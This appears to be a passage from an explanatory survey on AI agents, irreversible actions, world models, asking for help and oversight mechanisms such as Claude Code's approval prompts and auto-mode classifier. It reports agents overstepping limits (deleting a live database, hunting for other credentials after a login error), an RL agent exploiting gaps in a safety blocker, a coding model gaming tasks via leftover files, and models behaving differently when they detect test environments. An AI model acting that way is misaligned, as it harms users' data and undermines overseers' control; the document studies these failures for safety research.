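Without the other players' orders, GPT-6 Sol predicted that the plans would be about twice as successful as they were. With those orders, its estimate was accurate on average, but the plans were still worse than those the agent made in the engine, probably because the model also mispredicted the outcomes of conflicting moves. GPT-6 Sol used little reasoning in this experiment and had no training on the game's records, so a different set-up might do better. More records alone may not help much, though. When Ni and colleagues gave a smaller model 16 times as much training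 data, the share of movement-phase boards it predicted perfectly without the other players' orders rose only from 1.6% to 1.9%.

The replay was a severe test because the agent followed ten phases of orders from an imagined game without looking at the real board, while its opponents responded to the real one. An agent that acts once, looks at the result and plans again would correct some of these errors.

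A second experiment allowed for this. In each movement phase, the agent saw the real board, proposed several sets of orders, and used a world model to choose one. When the model was given the opponents' orders and ten options to compare, its choices were nearly as good as the real engine's. When it wasn't given those orders, the agent gained almost nothing. As the number of options rose to 32, the predicted gain of the chosen option kept growing without a matching rise in its real gain.

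### Correct messages and wrong states

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how accurately language models imitate software. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the complete state of a small software environment, a command, and the code that would execute it. The models had to predict the response and every change to the state. The researchers compared these predictions with the results of running the code. The benchmark has 400 cases from 167 environments, such as a fund manager's records or a login system.

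When a command changed nothing, the models predicted the resulting state correctly almost every time. When it did change something, they predicted the full new state in only 10% to 23% of cases, or 19% to 25% with extended reasoning. In a larger set of 1,300 cases, accuracy fell quickly as the number of changes grew. The models were right in 53% to 81% of cases with one change, 22% to 39% with two, and 1% to 6% with five. Beyond five changes, accuracy didn't fall steadily, partly because some commands make the same simple change many times.

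These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because predictions had to match exactly and some values, such as a task's completion time, depend on the clock when the program runs. A wrong timestamp is also much less serious than a missing customer. But other errors were substantial. When given a command to analyze Toyota's shares, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted a second analysis, of Sony's, that nobody had requested. In another case, it predicted an error because a task was "already completed", although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress. A false error like this could make an agent reject a safe action.

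In cases with at least three changes where the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still predicted the response exactly 50% to 64% of the time. An agent that read only the predicted response would miss the error in the state. In the PocketOS case, a world model could have correctly predicted that the server would accept the deletion without an error and still failed to predict that the rental firms' bookings would disappear.

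*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents language models built to simulate seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, websites and Android phones. The Qwen Team trained them on more than ten million records of real interactions and cites irreversible operations as one reason to use a simulator. In one of its examples, a large installation on a disk with only 2 GB free should finish downloading and then fail while unpacking, leaving the disk full and the downloaded file in place. A simulator that produced the right error message but did not keep the disk full would mislead the agent at the next step.

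The team's own benchmark, AgentWorldBench, compares a model's predictions with what real environments displayed when five leading models worked on established tasks. Graders assess each prediction on five dimensions, which allows for harmless differences in wording that an exact match would penalise. The Qwen Team reports that its models outperform existing frontier models on this test. But the test mainly measures how well a model predicts what the agent would see next. On many systems, a successful command to delete files prints nothing, so a model can predict the blank output perfectly without any information about what the files contained. *EnvSimBench* is stricter because it also checks the state that the agent doesn't see.

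### Why the best-looking action can be the most dangerous

An average error rate understates the danger of lookahead, because the agent doesn't choose at random among the model's predictions. Suppose the predicted value of action i is its true value plus an error:

v̂ᵢ = vᵢ + eᵢ.

Even if the errors average zero over all actions, the action with the highest v̂ is likely to be overestimated. Suppose every option is worth 0 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted value then averages 0.56 with 2 options, 1.54 with 10, and 2.07 with 32. Ni and colleagues found much the same pattern in Diplomacy, where more options raised the predicted gain but not the actual gain.

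The effect can be worse with irreversible actions. Dangerous shortcuts often look attractive because they skip the slow, careful steps. Suppose each proposed action has a 5% chance of being a fatal shortcut, the world model misses 10% of these shortcuts, and every one it misses looks better than any safe action. An agent that takes the first proposal the model doesn't reject chooses a fatal one about 0.5% of the time. An agent that compares n proposals and takes the best-looking one chooses a fatal one whenever the model has missed at least one. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

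| Proposals the agent compares | Chance of choosing a fatal action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 32 | 14.8% |

With 32 proposals, the agent is about three times as likely to choose a fatal action as if it took its first idea unchecked. In practice, some shortcuts will look no better than the safe options, so the risk would grow more slowly. Still, a long search can undo the benefit of a good screen. An agent that already has an acceptable action may be safer taking it than looking for a slightly better one.

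The model is also likely to be least accurate about fatal outcomes. If one action in 10,000 ends in disaster and researchers record 50,000 actions, the training data contain about five disasters. A model that never predicts a disaster is right 99.99% of the time, so high overall accuracy doesn't show that it can predict them. The real data may contain even fewer disasters because careful operators avoid dangerous actions, as with the delivery robot's record of safe trips. A language model's training data include accident reports, which probably helps with familiar hazards. Simulators such as *Qwen-AgentWorld* can also produce rare failures, but someone has to think of each failure and request it.

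### Committing only to facts the agent has checked

One way to limit these errors is to use predictions to reject plans but never to approve them. Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, builds an agent on this principle. The agent keeps one record of facts it has observed in the environment and a separate record of the world model's predictions.

A language model first proposes several plans and lists what each one requires. A plan to cool an apple and put it in the microwave, for example, depends on where the apple is and whether the microwave is open. For each unknown fact p, the world model gives an estimate μ between 0 and 1 of whether p is true, and a measure σ of its uncertainty. If μ is close to 0.5 or σ is high, the agent goes and looks. Otherwise, it records a guess and discards the plans that require the opposite. Each guess depends only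 on observed facts, so a wrong guess can't become evidence for the next.

Before the agent commits to a plan, a verifier checks the plan's requirements against the observed facts and what follows logically from them. It ignores the guesses. A wrong guess can make the agent discard a good plan and waste time, but it can't make a bad plan pass. If ε(p) is the greatest chance that the check of fact p gives a wrong answer, then

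P(the plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(p),

where the sum covers every fact the agent checked after the start. With five checks that are each wrong at most 1% of the time, the plan is feasible with a probability of at least 95%.

In Qu's test on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, the method succeeded in 98.7% of them, compared with 98.3% for the best earlier agent, a difference of less than one task. Removing the verifier had a larger effect. The failure rate rose from 2% to 9%, and the agent had to replan twice as often. On a set of science tasks, the method scored 58.6 on unfamiliar tasks, against 54.8 for the next best agent, although one passage of the paper still describes that experiment as future work.

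The ALFWorld result also depended on learning from failed attempts. The agent succeeded in 88% of tasks in the first round and reached about 98% only after three or four rounds of corrections. For an agent with only one customer database, the first-round figure is the relevant one. ALFWorld is also one of the forgiving environments that Kambhampati and colleagues criticised, so the test doesn't show how well the method prevents irreversible mistakes.

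Another gap in the algorithm is that the agent doesn't go back to check a fact once it has recorded a confident guess about it. If the chosen plan depends on that fact and the agent can't infer it from its observations, the verifier rejects the plan and the agent has to start again. This is safe but inefficient, and checking the chosen plan's remaining guesses just before committing could fix it.

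Qu notes that a check may itself be irreversible, since opening a container already changes the environment. For example, opening a sterile package to see whether the instrument inside is intact makes the instrument unsterile. In the migration, reading the old server's connection log would harmlessly show which programs still use the database, but shutting the database down and waiting for complaints could interrupt a payroll run.

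The guarantee also covers only the requirements on the plan's list, which a language model writes, so a feasible plan can still do harm. If the list omits "no other program reads the old database", the agent can check every listed fact correctly and then delete data that the payroll program needs. At PocketOS, the missing requirement would have been that the volume served only the staging environment.

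## When should an agent ask for help instead of trying?

An agent that has to learn by itself has no safe strategy in the hall with two identical doors, but it could protect itself by asking one question of a caretaker who knows the building. Real tasks are harder because almost every step brings a slightly different situation. If the agent asked for help at every step, the caretaker might as well do the job, so the agent also has to judge which situations it can handle alone.

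### Counting the total risk

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the agent a mentor, a person or system that it can ask what to do. At each of T steps, the agent observes a situation x_t and either chooses an action y_t or asks. If it asks, the mentor answers with the action it would take, and the agent takes it. Let μ_t(x_t, y_t) be the probability that the action avoids a catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. A catastrophe here is any harm that nobody can repair.

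The agent's chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these probabilities. Its regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and its own:

R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t),

where π^m is the mentor's policy. Because the probabilities multiply, small risks add up quickly, as they did for the agent with the red button. Most learning theory asks only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero, which is too weak here. A risk of 1/√T per step does shrink as T grows, but over 10,000 steps it means a 1% risk each time and practically no chance of survival. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero, so that it eventually works almost alone.

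The agent never observes the probabilities. This is realistic, since a driver who runs a red light and gets home safely learns only that there was no crash. All the agent's information comes from the mentor's answers, so it must be able to use an answer more than once. The assumption that allows this is called local generalization:

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

If the agent is in situation x and takes the action the mentor recommended in situation x′, the safety of that action differs from the safety of what the mentor would do in x by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

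### Why a safe mentor isn't enough

Even this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the agent's expected regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided.

In the proof, each situation is a random point between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The range is split into equal sections, and in each one, one action is always safe while the other is harmless at the edges and riskiest in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without breaking the assumption, so the agent learns nothing about the next section from an answer about this one.

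With L = 1, 10,000 sections and a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, and it guesses wrong there about half the time. A wrong guess leads to a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 0.001%. For catastrophe to be this likely, the number of sections has to be well above the number of questions and well below the number of steps. With a million sections, each wrong action would carry so little risk that even an agent that always chose wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

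### When asking works

The construction depends on a mentor whose behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, with a separate rule for every section. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension. For two actions, it is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. Rules of the form "shut the pump down above a certain temperature" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule shuts the pump down at one temperature and lets it run at a higher one. If the VC dimension is finite and no small group of situations comes up far more often than it would by chance, both the regret and how often the agent asks for help approach zero. The result also holds when an opponent chooses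 every situation, if a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite. Standard learning without catastrophes requires the same conditions, so in this sense learning with catastrophes is no harder than standard learning when the agent has a mentor.

The algorithm proposes actions using an established method called Hedge, which gives each candidate policy a weight, lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers, and picks a policy at random according to the weights. The agent also asks the mentor occasional questions at random to keep the weights accurate. It takes a proposed action only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks for help. Hedge keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each one mild because the agent makes a mistake only near a situation where the same action was right.

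For example, the migration agent could delete a temporary table without asking if an administrator had recommended deleting a similar one. It would have to ask before deleting its first customer database.

### From survival to useful work

An agent that only has to avoid catastrophes could stay somewhere safe forever. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent with a mentor can also earn a high reward in an MDP with traps and no resets, while asking for help less and less often. A year later, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that it can, under similar assumptions.

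Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and then act separately. If the mentor enters the good room and the agent enters the worthless one, regret grows by one point at every later step.

The proof builds up the algorithm in stages. It starts with a learner that sees the right answer at every step, then lets it see the answer only when it asks, and then adds the check for unfamiliar situations. The last stage changes nothing in the algorithm. It shows that

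regret ≤ (T + 1) × R,

where R is an upper limit on the total extra risk of catastrophe that the agent takes compared with the mentor. If R is 1% in a run of a million steps, the agent loses at most about 10,000 points out of a possible million.

An agent that stays in the hall is safe but earns little, and it would violate the algorithm's guarantee if its mentor went through the good door. The algorithm never observes rewards or risks, and the guarantee covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including one that counts missing the good room as the catastrophe.

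According to Plaut and colleagues, two papers from 2019, by Kosoy and by Maillard and others, already had regret guarantees for agents with outside help in such environments. Both assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one of them. The newer result allows infinitely many, which is closer to reality, but the number of questions is very large. If n numbers describe a situation, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Without constants and logarithms, this gives:

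| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of steps with a question in a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Ten numbers would be too few to describe a company's servers. Plaut and colleagues accept that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that the agent would ask far fewer questions if it started with a record of the mentor's decisions, because it wouldn't have to ask about every kind of situation.

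### An agent that asks when it expects to learn

Cohen and colleagues propose the Mentee agent in response to their theorem about agents that must try everything. The agent has beliefs about how its environment works and how its mentor behaves. It asks the mentor for help more often when it expects the mentor's actions, and their results, to change these beliefs.

Let V_{m,k} be the amount of information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from letting the mentor act for m steps. Mentee measures this as the expected divergence between its beliefs afterwards and its beliefs before. It then hands the next step to the mentor with probability

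β = Σ_m Σ_{k<m} 1/(m²(m+1)) × min(1, (η/m) · V_{m,k}),

where η determines how readily it asks. The weights 1/(m²(m+1)) add up to at most 1, so β is a valid probability. The sum includes earlier values of V because some lessons take several steps in a row, and Mentee would seldom see them through if it decided afresh each time. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

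Cohen and colleagues prove that β approaches zero and that the value of Mentee's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Unlike an agent that only imitates, it can surpass its mentor. In their test, agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 6.7% of steps and scored higher than its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves.

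The guarantee does not ensure that Mentee avoids traps. Cohen and colleagues point out that only its exploration is safe, and that it may still walk into a trap when it acts on a wrong belief. In the hall, it would open whichever door it favoured on any step when it happened not to defer. The theorem also compares Mentee with the mentor only from Mentee's current situation, so a Mentee locked in the worthless room would still meet the standard, as it would with asymptotic optimality. The regret measure used by Plaut and colleagues would count this as a failure.

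### A person who can say no

A mentor can also watch the agent and block dangerous actions, leaving it free to choose the rest. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than Mentee if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over from the person while the agent trained at full speed.

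Dying in an Atari game does no harm, so the researchers chose what to count as a catastrophe:

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 50 times fewer deaths per frame, but not zero |

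Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents that received the penalty but had no Blocker caused far fewer, though they never stopped completely. In Pong, they continued because of the kind of forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described, so the Blocker had to stay in place permanently. The same Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

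Road Runner was harder because the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by playing the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. But an agent that gains from a forbidden outcome will, in effect, search for the Blocker's errors, and after 16 million frames the Road Runner agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise that position. The death rate rose almost to what it had been without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

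They also estimated how much human time the method needs:

time = seconds per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, a person had to watch for 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The time was short because the untrained agent kept attempting the catastrophe. A safer agent attempts it less often, so collecting examples takes longer. If the agent had already learned to avoid the catastrophe in a similar game, it would have made about one attempt per 100,000 observations, and a person would have had to watch for 110 days without a break. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player explores many rooms with dangerous ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

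In the experiment, a person could avert every catastrophe at the last moment. A person could also avert the deletion in the migration example, but only if they knew about payroll, because otherwise they would see no reason to block it.

More recent robotics research aims to reduce how much people have to monitor robots. In *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), a second learning agent decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, though a person can still take over in an emergency. In *When to Ask for Help*, people also don't have to monitor the robot constantly, but it asks for help only once it is stuck, which would be too late if an agent had already deleted a database.

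### Approval prompts

Coding agents use a simpler rule. Claude Code's standard setting was to ask for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The agent doesn't need to recognise an unfamiliar situation because it always asks before these actions. But reviewing hundreds of harmless requests uses up the user's attention.

When an agent asks for permission too often, users may stop reading the prompts, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Users approve 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users don't read the prompts, since most commands are safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything. But a quarter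 of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also measured attention more directly. It had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

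The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people with something to lose might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Even if real users did three times as well, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands. The decline over a session also means that additional prompts can make a person a less safe mentor. An agent that asked only about the few actions that matter would probably get better answers.

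### A classifier in place of the user

In auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. For other actions, a fast yes-or-no check leans towards blocking, and a slower check reasons about whatever the fast one flagged. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

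The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. It did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The fast check alone missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for both checks together.

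Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

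When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user. This limit matters because each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss a dangerous command. If it misses 11% of them and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three dangerous commands gets at least one through about 30% of the time, and an agent that tries 20 does so about 90% of the time. Most blocked agents presumably don't try repeated dangerous commands, but the Road Runner agent did something similar.

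### Would the agent ask the right person?

With approval prompts and auto mode, the agent doesn't decide when to ask. Anthropic's log of internal incidents contains cases where the agent should have asked but didn't. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, the agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials, as the PocketOS agent did. These cases were selected because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail to ask. A fair test would also include tasks where the agent has no reason to ask, since otherwise an agent that always asked would get a perfect score.

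Approval prompts also differ from the kind of help assumed in the proofs. The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' work shows what it would do, while a user at a prompt judges what the agent proposes. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may never take a certain dangerous course of action, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and still not recognise the danger when somebody else proposes it. An engineer who would never have thought of deleting a storage volume to fix a login error might approve a command to delete one. Asking "What would you do about this error?" would be safer than asking "May I run this command?", but it takes more of the engineer's time.

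The guarantees also depend on how careful the mentor is, since they only ensure that the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no reliably safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid the application altogether.

Their mentor also answers before the agent has to act. The migration agent can meet this condition because it can leave the old database running overnight until an administrator replies. A robot already halfway across a busy street can't wait for an answer, so it would have to ask before leaving the kerb.

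The hardest condition to meet is that the agent must recognise unfamiliar situations. The proofs assume that it observes the whole state and measures distances between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. They answer the objection that small differences can be dangerous by arguing that a good description of the situation would place a safe case and a dangerous one far apart. This works only if the description includes the facts that distinguish the two cases.

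Suppose the migration agent has deleted 40 old test databases, each time on an administrator's advice. The customer database now looks much like them because its tables exist on the new server, the record counts match and the application no longer uses it. The payroll program still depends on it, but the agent hasn't observed that program, so it treats the situation as familiar and doesn't ask. A fixed rule requiring approval to delete any live database would make it ask anyway. But an administrator who has never heard of the payroll program would approve the deletion, so the question should also go to the people who run payroll.

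## How do deployed systems learn from real outcomes?

The administrator approves deleting the old database, so an agent trained on the administrator's approvals would learn to delete it. Training on what happened to the company afterwards could teach the agent that the deletion was a mistake. Some developers already train AI systems on real outcomes, and they have had to find ways to measure those outcomes and limit the harm from failures.

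### The case for learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the general case for learning from real outcomes. They argue that AI developers are running out of human data that can still improve a strong agent. Developers usually refine language models with ratings from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call "human prejudgement". An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters underestimate, so the raters' knowledge limits how good it can become.

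Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from grounded rewards, signals that arise in the environment after the agent acts. An agent that gives health advice could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A person can also provide the signal, as long as they report a consequence of what the agent did. For example, someone who has eaten a cake knows more about how it tastes than an expert who has only read the recipe. Silver and Sutton also point out that an agent trained only on the ideas of 300 years ago would reason about physics in Newton's terms, and would need experiments to get any further.

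One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The program only validates proofs, so AlphaProof could fail any number of times without causing harm. The example supports learning from experience but offers little evidence about learning where mistakes are permanent.

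An agent may pursue a measured signal at the expense of what the user wants. Silver and Sutton propose a reward that combines several signals and changes when users are dissatisfied. They imagine an agent that makes too many paperclips, and suggest that signs of human concern could change its reward before it uses up the Earth's resources. They accept that this can't guarantee that the agent will do what people want. This approach also works only if the harm builds up gradually and somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, users can express concern only after the data is lost.

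Silver and Sutton also expect real experiments to slow AI progress, because experiments such as drug trials take a long time. But an agent can still act quickly when feedback is slow. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, and the customers noticed the next morning.

In the blog post *Entry #3*, Sans accuses Silver and Sutton of dismissing profound difficulties and using highly speculative terms. This is partly unfair, since they discuss several risks and concede that people will have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. They say less about how an agent should gain experience it might not survive. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton illustrated his view in a talk with a video of an infant crawling around and examining toys. The infant was in a play area, where adults normally make sure mistakes do little harm.

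### Robots that practise on real hardware

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains one or two robot arms directly on a physical task. The tasks included inserting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf, and using a whip to knock one block out of a Jenga tower.

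The researchers train a classifier to recognise success in camera images because the motherboard doesn't signal to the robot when the card is in place. They collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure in around five minutes by operating the robot by remote control. They also record 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task. The robot then practises and receives a reward only when the classifier detects success. For the Jenga task, a person judges each attempt instead.

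During most of training, a person watches and can take over with a 3D mouse if the robot arm gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from. The algorithm learns from these corrections as well as from the robot's own attempts. The person intervenes often at first and not at all by the end.

Between attempts, either the robot followed a programmed motion to restore the starting position or a person put the parts back. The researchers also set a goal that made resets easier, which was to push the memory card fully into its slot without triggering the lock that would hold it there.

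For tasks that involve contact, a separate controller limits the force. It acts like a damped spring that pulls the arm towards the position chosen by the policy. A distant target would normally produce a large force, so the controller treats the distance as never more than Δ. The force then can't exceed

k_p Δ + 2 k_d Δ f,

where k_p is the stiffness of the spring, k_d is the damping and f is the controller's frequency. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a Δ of 1 cm, for example, the first term is 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. This lets the policy try random movements with less risk of breaking something. In the two fastest tasks, Jenga and flipping an object in a pan, the policy sets the forces itself.

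After training, the robots succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each task, and in all 10 attempts to assemble the whole shelf. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, while fitting a timing belt took 6. Policies trained only to imitate people averaged about 50%. Luo and colleagues also removed some of the human help on three tasks, with these success rates:

| Human help | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object |
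|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Other researchers now use HIL-SERL as a baseline. For example, *ReF-HIL* (2026) tests it on five other physical tasks. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises this family of methods for making the robot learn each task as a single whole and for not explicitly handling changes in what the cameras see.

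### Learning from a pass or a fail

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained robots for longer jobs. The model, also called π∗0.6, turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then practised folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso.

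A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. An attempt to assemble a box can take ten minutes, so this outcome feedback doesn't identify the movement that caused a failure. To find it, the training method, RECAP, uses a second network that learns from all the labelled attempts to predict how many steps remain before success. The prediction V is a negative number, so −300 means 300 steps to go. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1. The advantage of the movements in the next N steps is

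A = −N + V(after the N steps) − V(before them).

Suppose V is −300 at first and −200 after 50 steps. Then A = −50 − 200 + 300 = 50, so the robot has made 50 steps more progress than predicted. If it drops the shirt instead and V falls to −400, A is −150. RECAP labels each movement by whether its advantage is above a threshold and trains the policy on both kinds. In use, it instructs the robot to produce the better kind. RECAP thus uses hundreds of simple verdicts to make rough judgments of individual movements.

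In some tasks, an expert also watches the robot and takes over by remote control to correct mistakes. RECAP labels every correction as good. Amin and colleagues caution that interruptions are disruptive and even experts are inconsistent, so corrections mainly help with large mistakes. Corrections can't, for example, teach the robot to work faster.

The final version completed more than twice as many espresso and varied laundry tasks per hour as the same model did before it practised, and it failed about half as often. It succeeded in over 90% of attempts on every main task except varied laundry. In a separate test, the researchers wanted to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

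| | HIL-SERL | π∗0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What provided the verdict? | An image classifier, or a person for Jenga | A person |
| Who reset the scene? | A person or a programmed motion | People |
| Who corrected the robot? | A person with a 3D mouse, in most tasks | An expert by remote control, in some tasks |
| What limited the force? | The controller, in tasks with contact | The main text specifies no limit |
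| How much practice did it need? | 1 to 6 hours per task | 600 attempts for T-shirts and shorts, 1,920 for boxes |
| How often did it succeed? | 100% | Over 90% in most tasks |

For the box task, each of the two rounds had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with interventions. Each attempt could last up to ten minutes, so a round could take up to 160 hours of robot time.

Both projects depended on things that an ordinary workplace doesn't provide. For shirt folding, the researchers had to arrange for each result to be judged, for someone to demonstrate better movements, and for the shirt to be returned to the basket for another attempt. Failures were also mild. Most of the failed box attempts, for example, ran out of time. In the database migration, an administrator could identify the failure and explain what should have been done instead, but nobody could provide a second attempt after the deletion.

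### What is lost between simulation and reality

Developers often start in a simulator when early failures would be too expensive on real hardware. Luo and colleagues cite successful examples with walking robots and fast drones. A simulator also lets many copies of a robot practise at once.

But the policy may learn to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. Suppose a robot holds a 200-gram object between two fingers. To keep it from slipping, each finger must press with a force of at least

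F = mg / (2μ),

where m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the friction. If the simulator sets μ to 0.5, a force of 2 newtons is enough. If the real value is 0.3, the robot needs about 3.3 newtons, so a policy that learned to press with 2.5 newtons never drops anything in simulation and drops everything in reality.

A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies friction, weight and other properties during training. A policy trained with friction coefficients (μ) from 0.2 to 0.6 would learn to press with about 5 newtons, which works across the whole range. But a grip that firm might crush something fragile that 3.3 newtons would have held safely. Randomisation also covers only the properties that the developer thought to vary, and some physical effects are hard to simulate at all. Luo and colleagues consider the Jenga whip's interaction with the air too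 complex to model.

Moving from simulation to real tasks can also mean losing a clearly defined goal. Silver and Sutton note that earlier agents mastered simulated problems with one precise reward, such as winning at Go, but their success didn't carry over to open-ended tasks with many vaguer goals.

Software is easier to simulate than a robot's surroundings, because a test computer can run the same commands as the real one. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor trained its coding agent, Composer 2, in an environment that closely imitates the real product. Cursor says it trained the next version, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many artificial tasks. In one type of task, the agent rebuilds a feature deleted from a working program, and automated tests check the result.

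Even a realistic training environment can teach a model the wrong behaviour. Random Chaos, a technology blog, reports that Composer 2.5 sometimes recovered details of the deleted code from leftover files instead of working them out. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and then behaves differently. If so, a model could act carefully in a simulated deletion test and carelessly on a live server, or the other way round.

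### Software trained on its users' reactions

The person using a coding agent is the hardest part of its environment to simulate. Cursor avoids this problem by also training on real users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company did this for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

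0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

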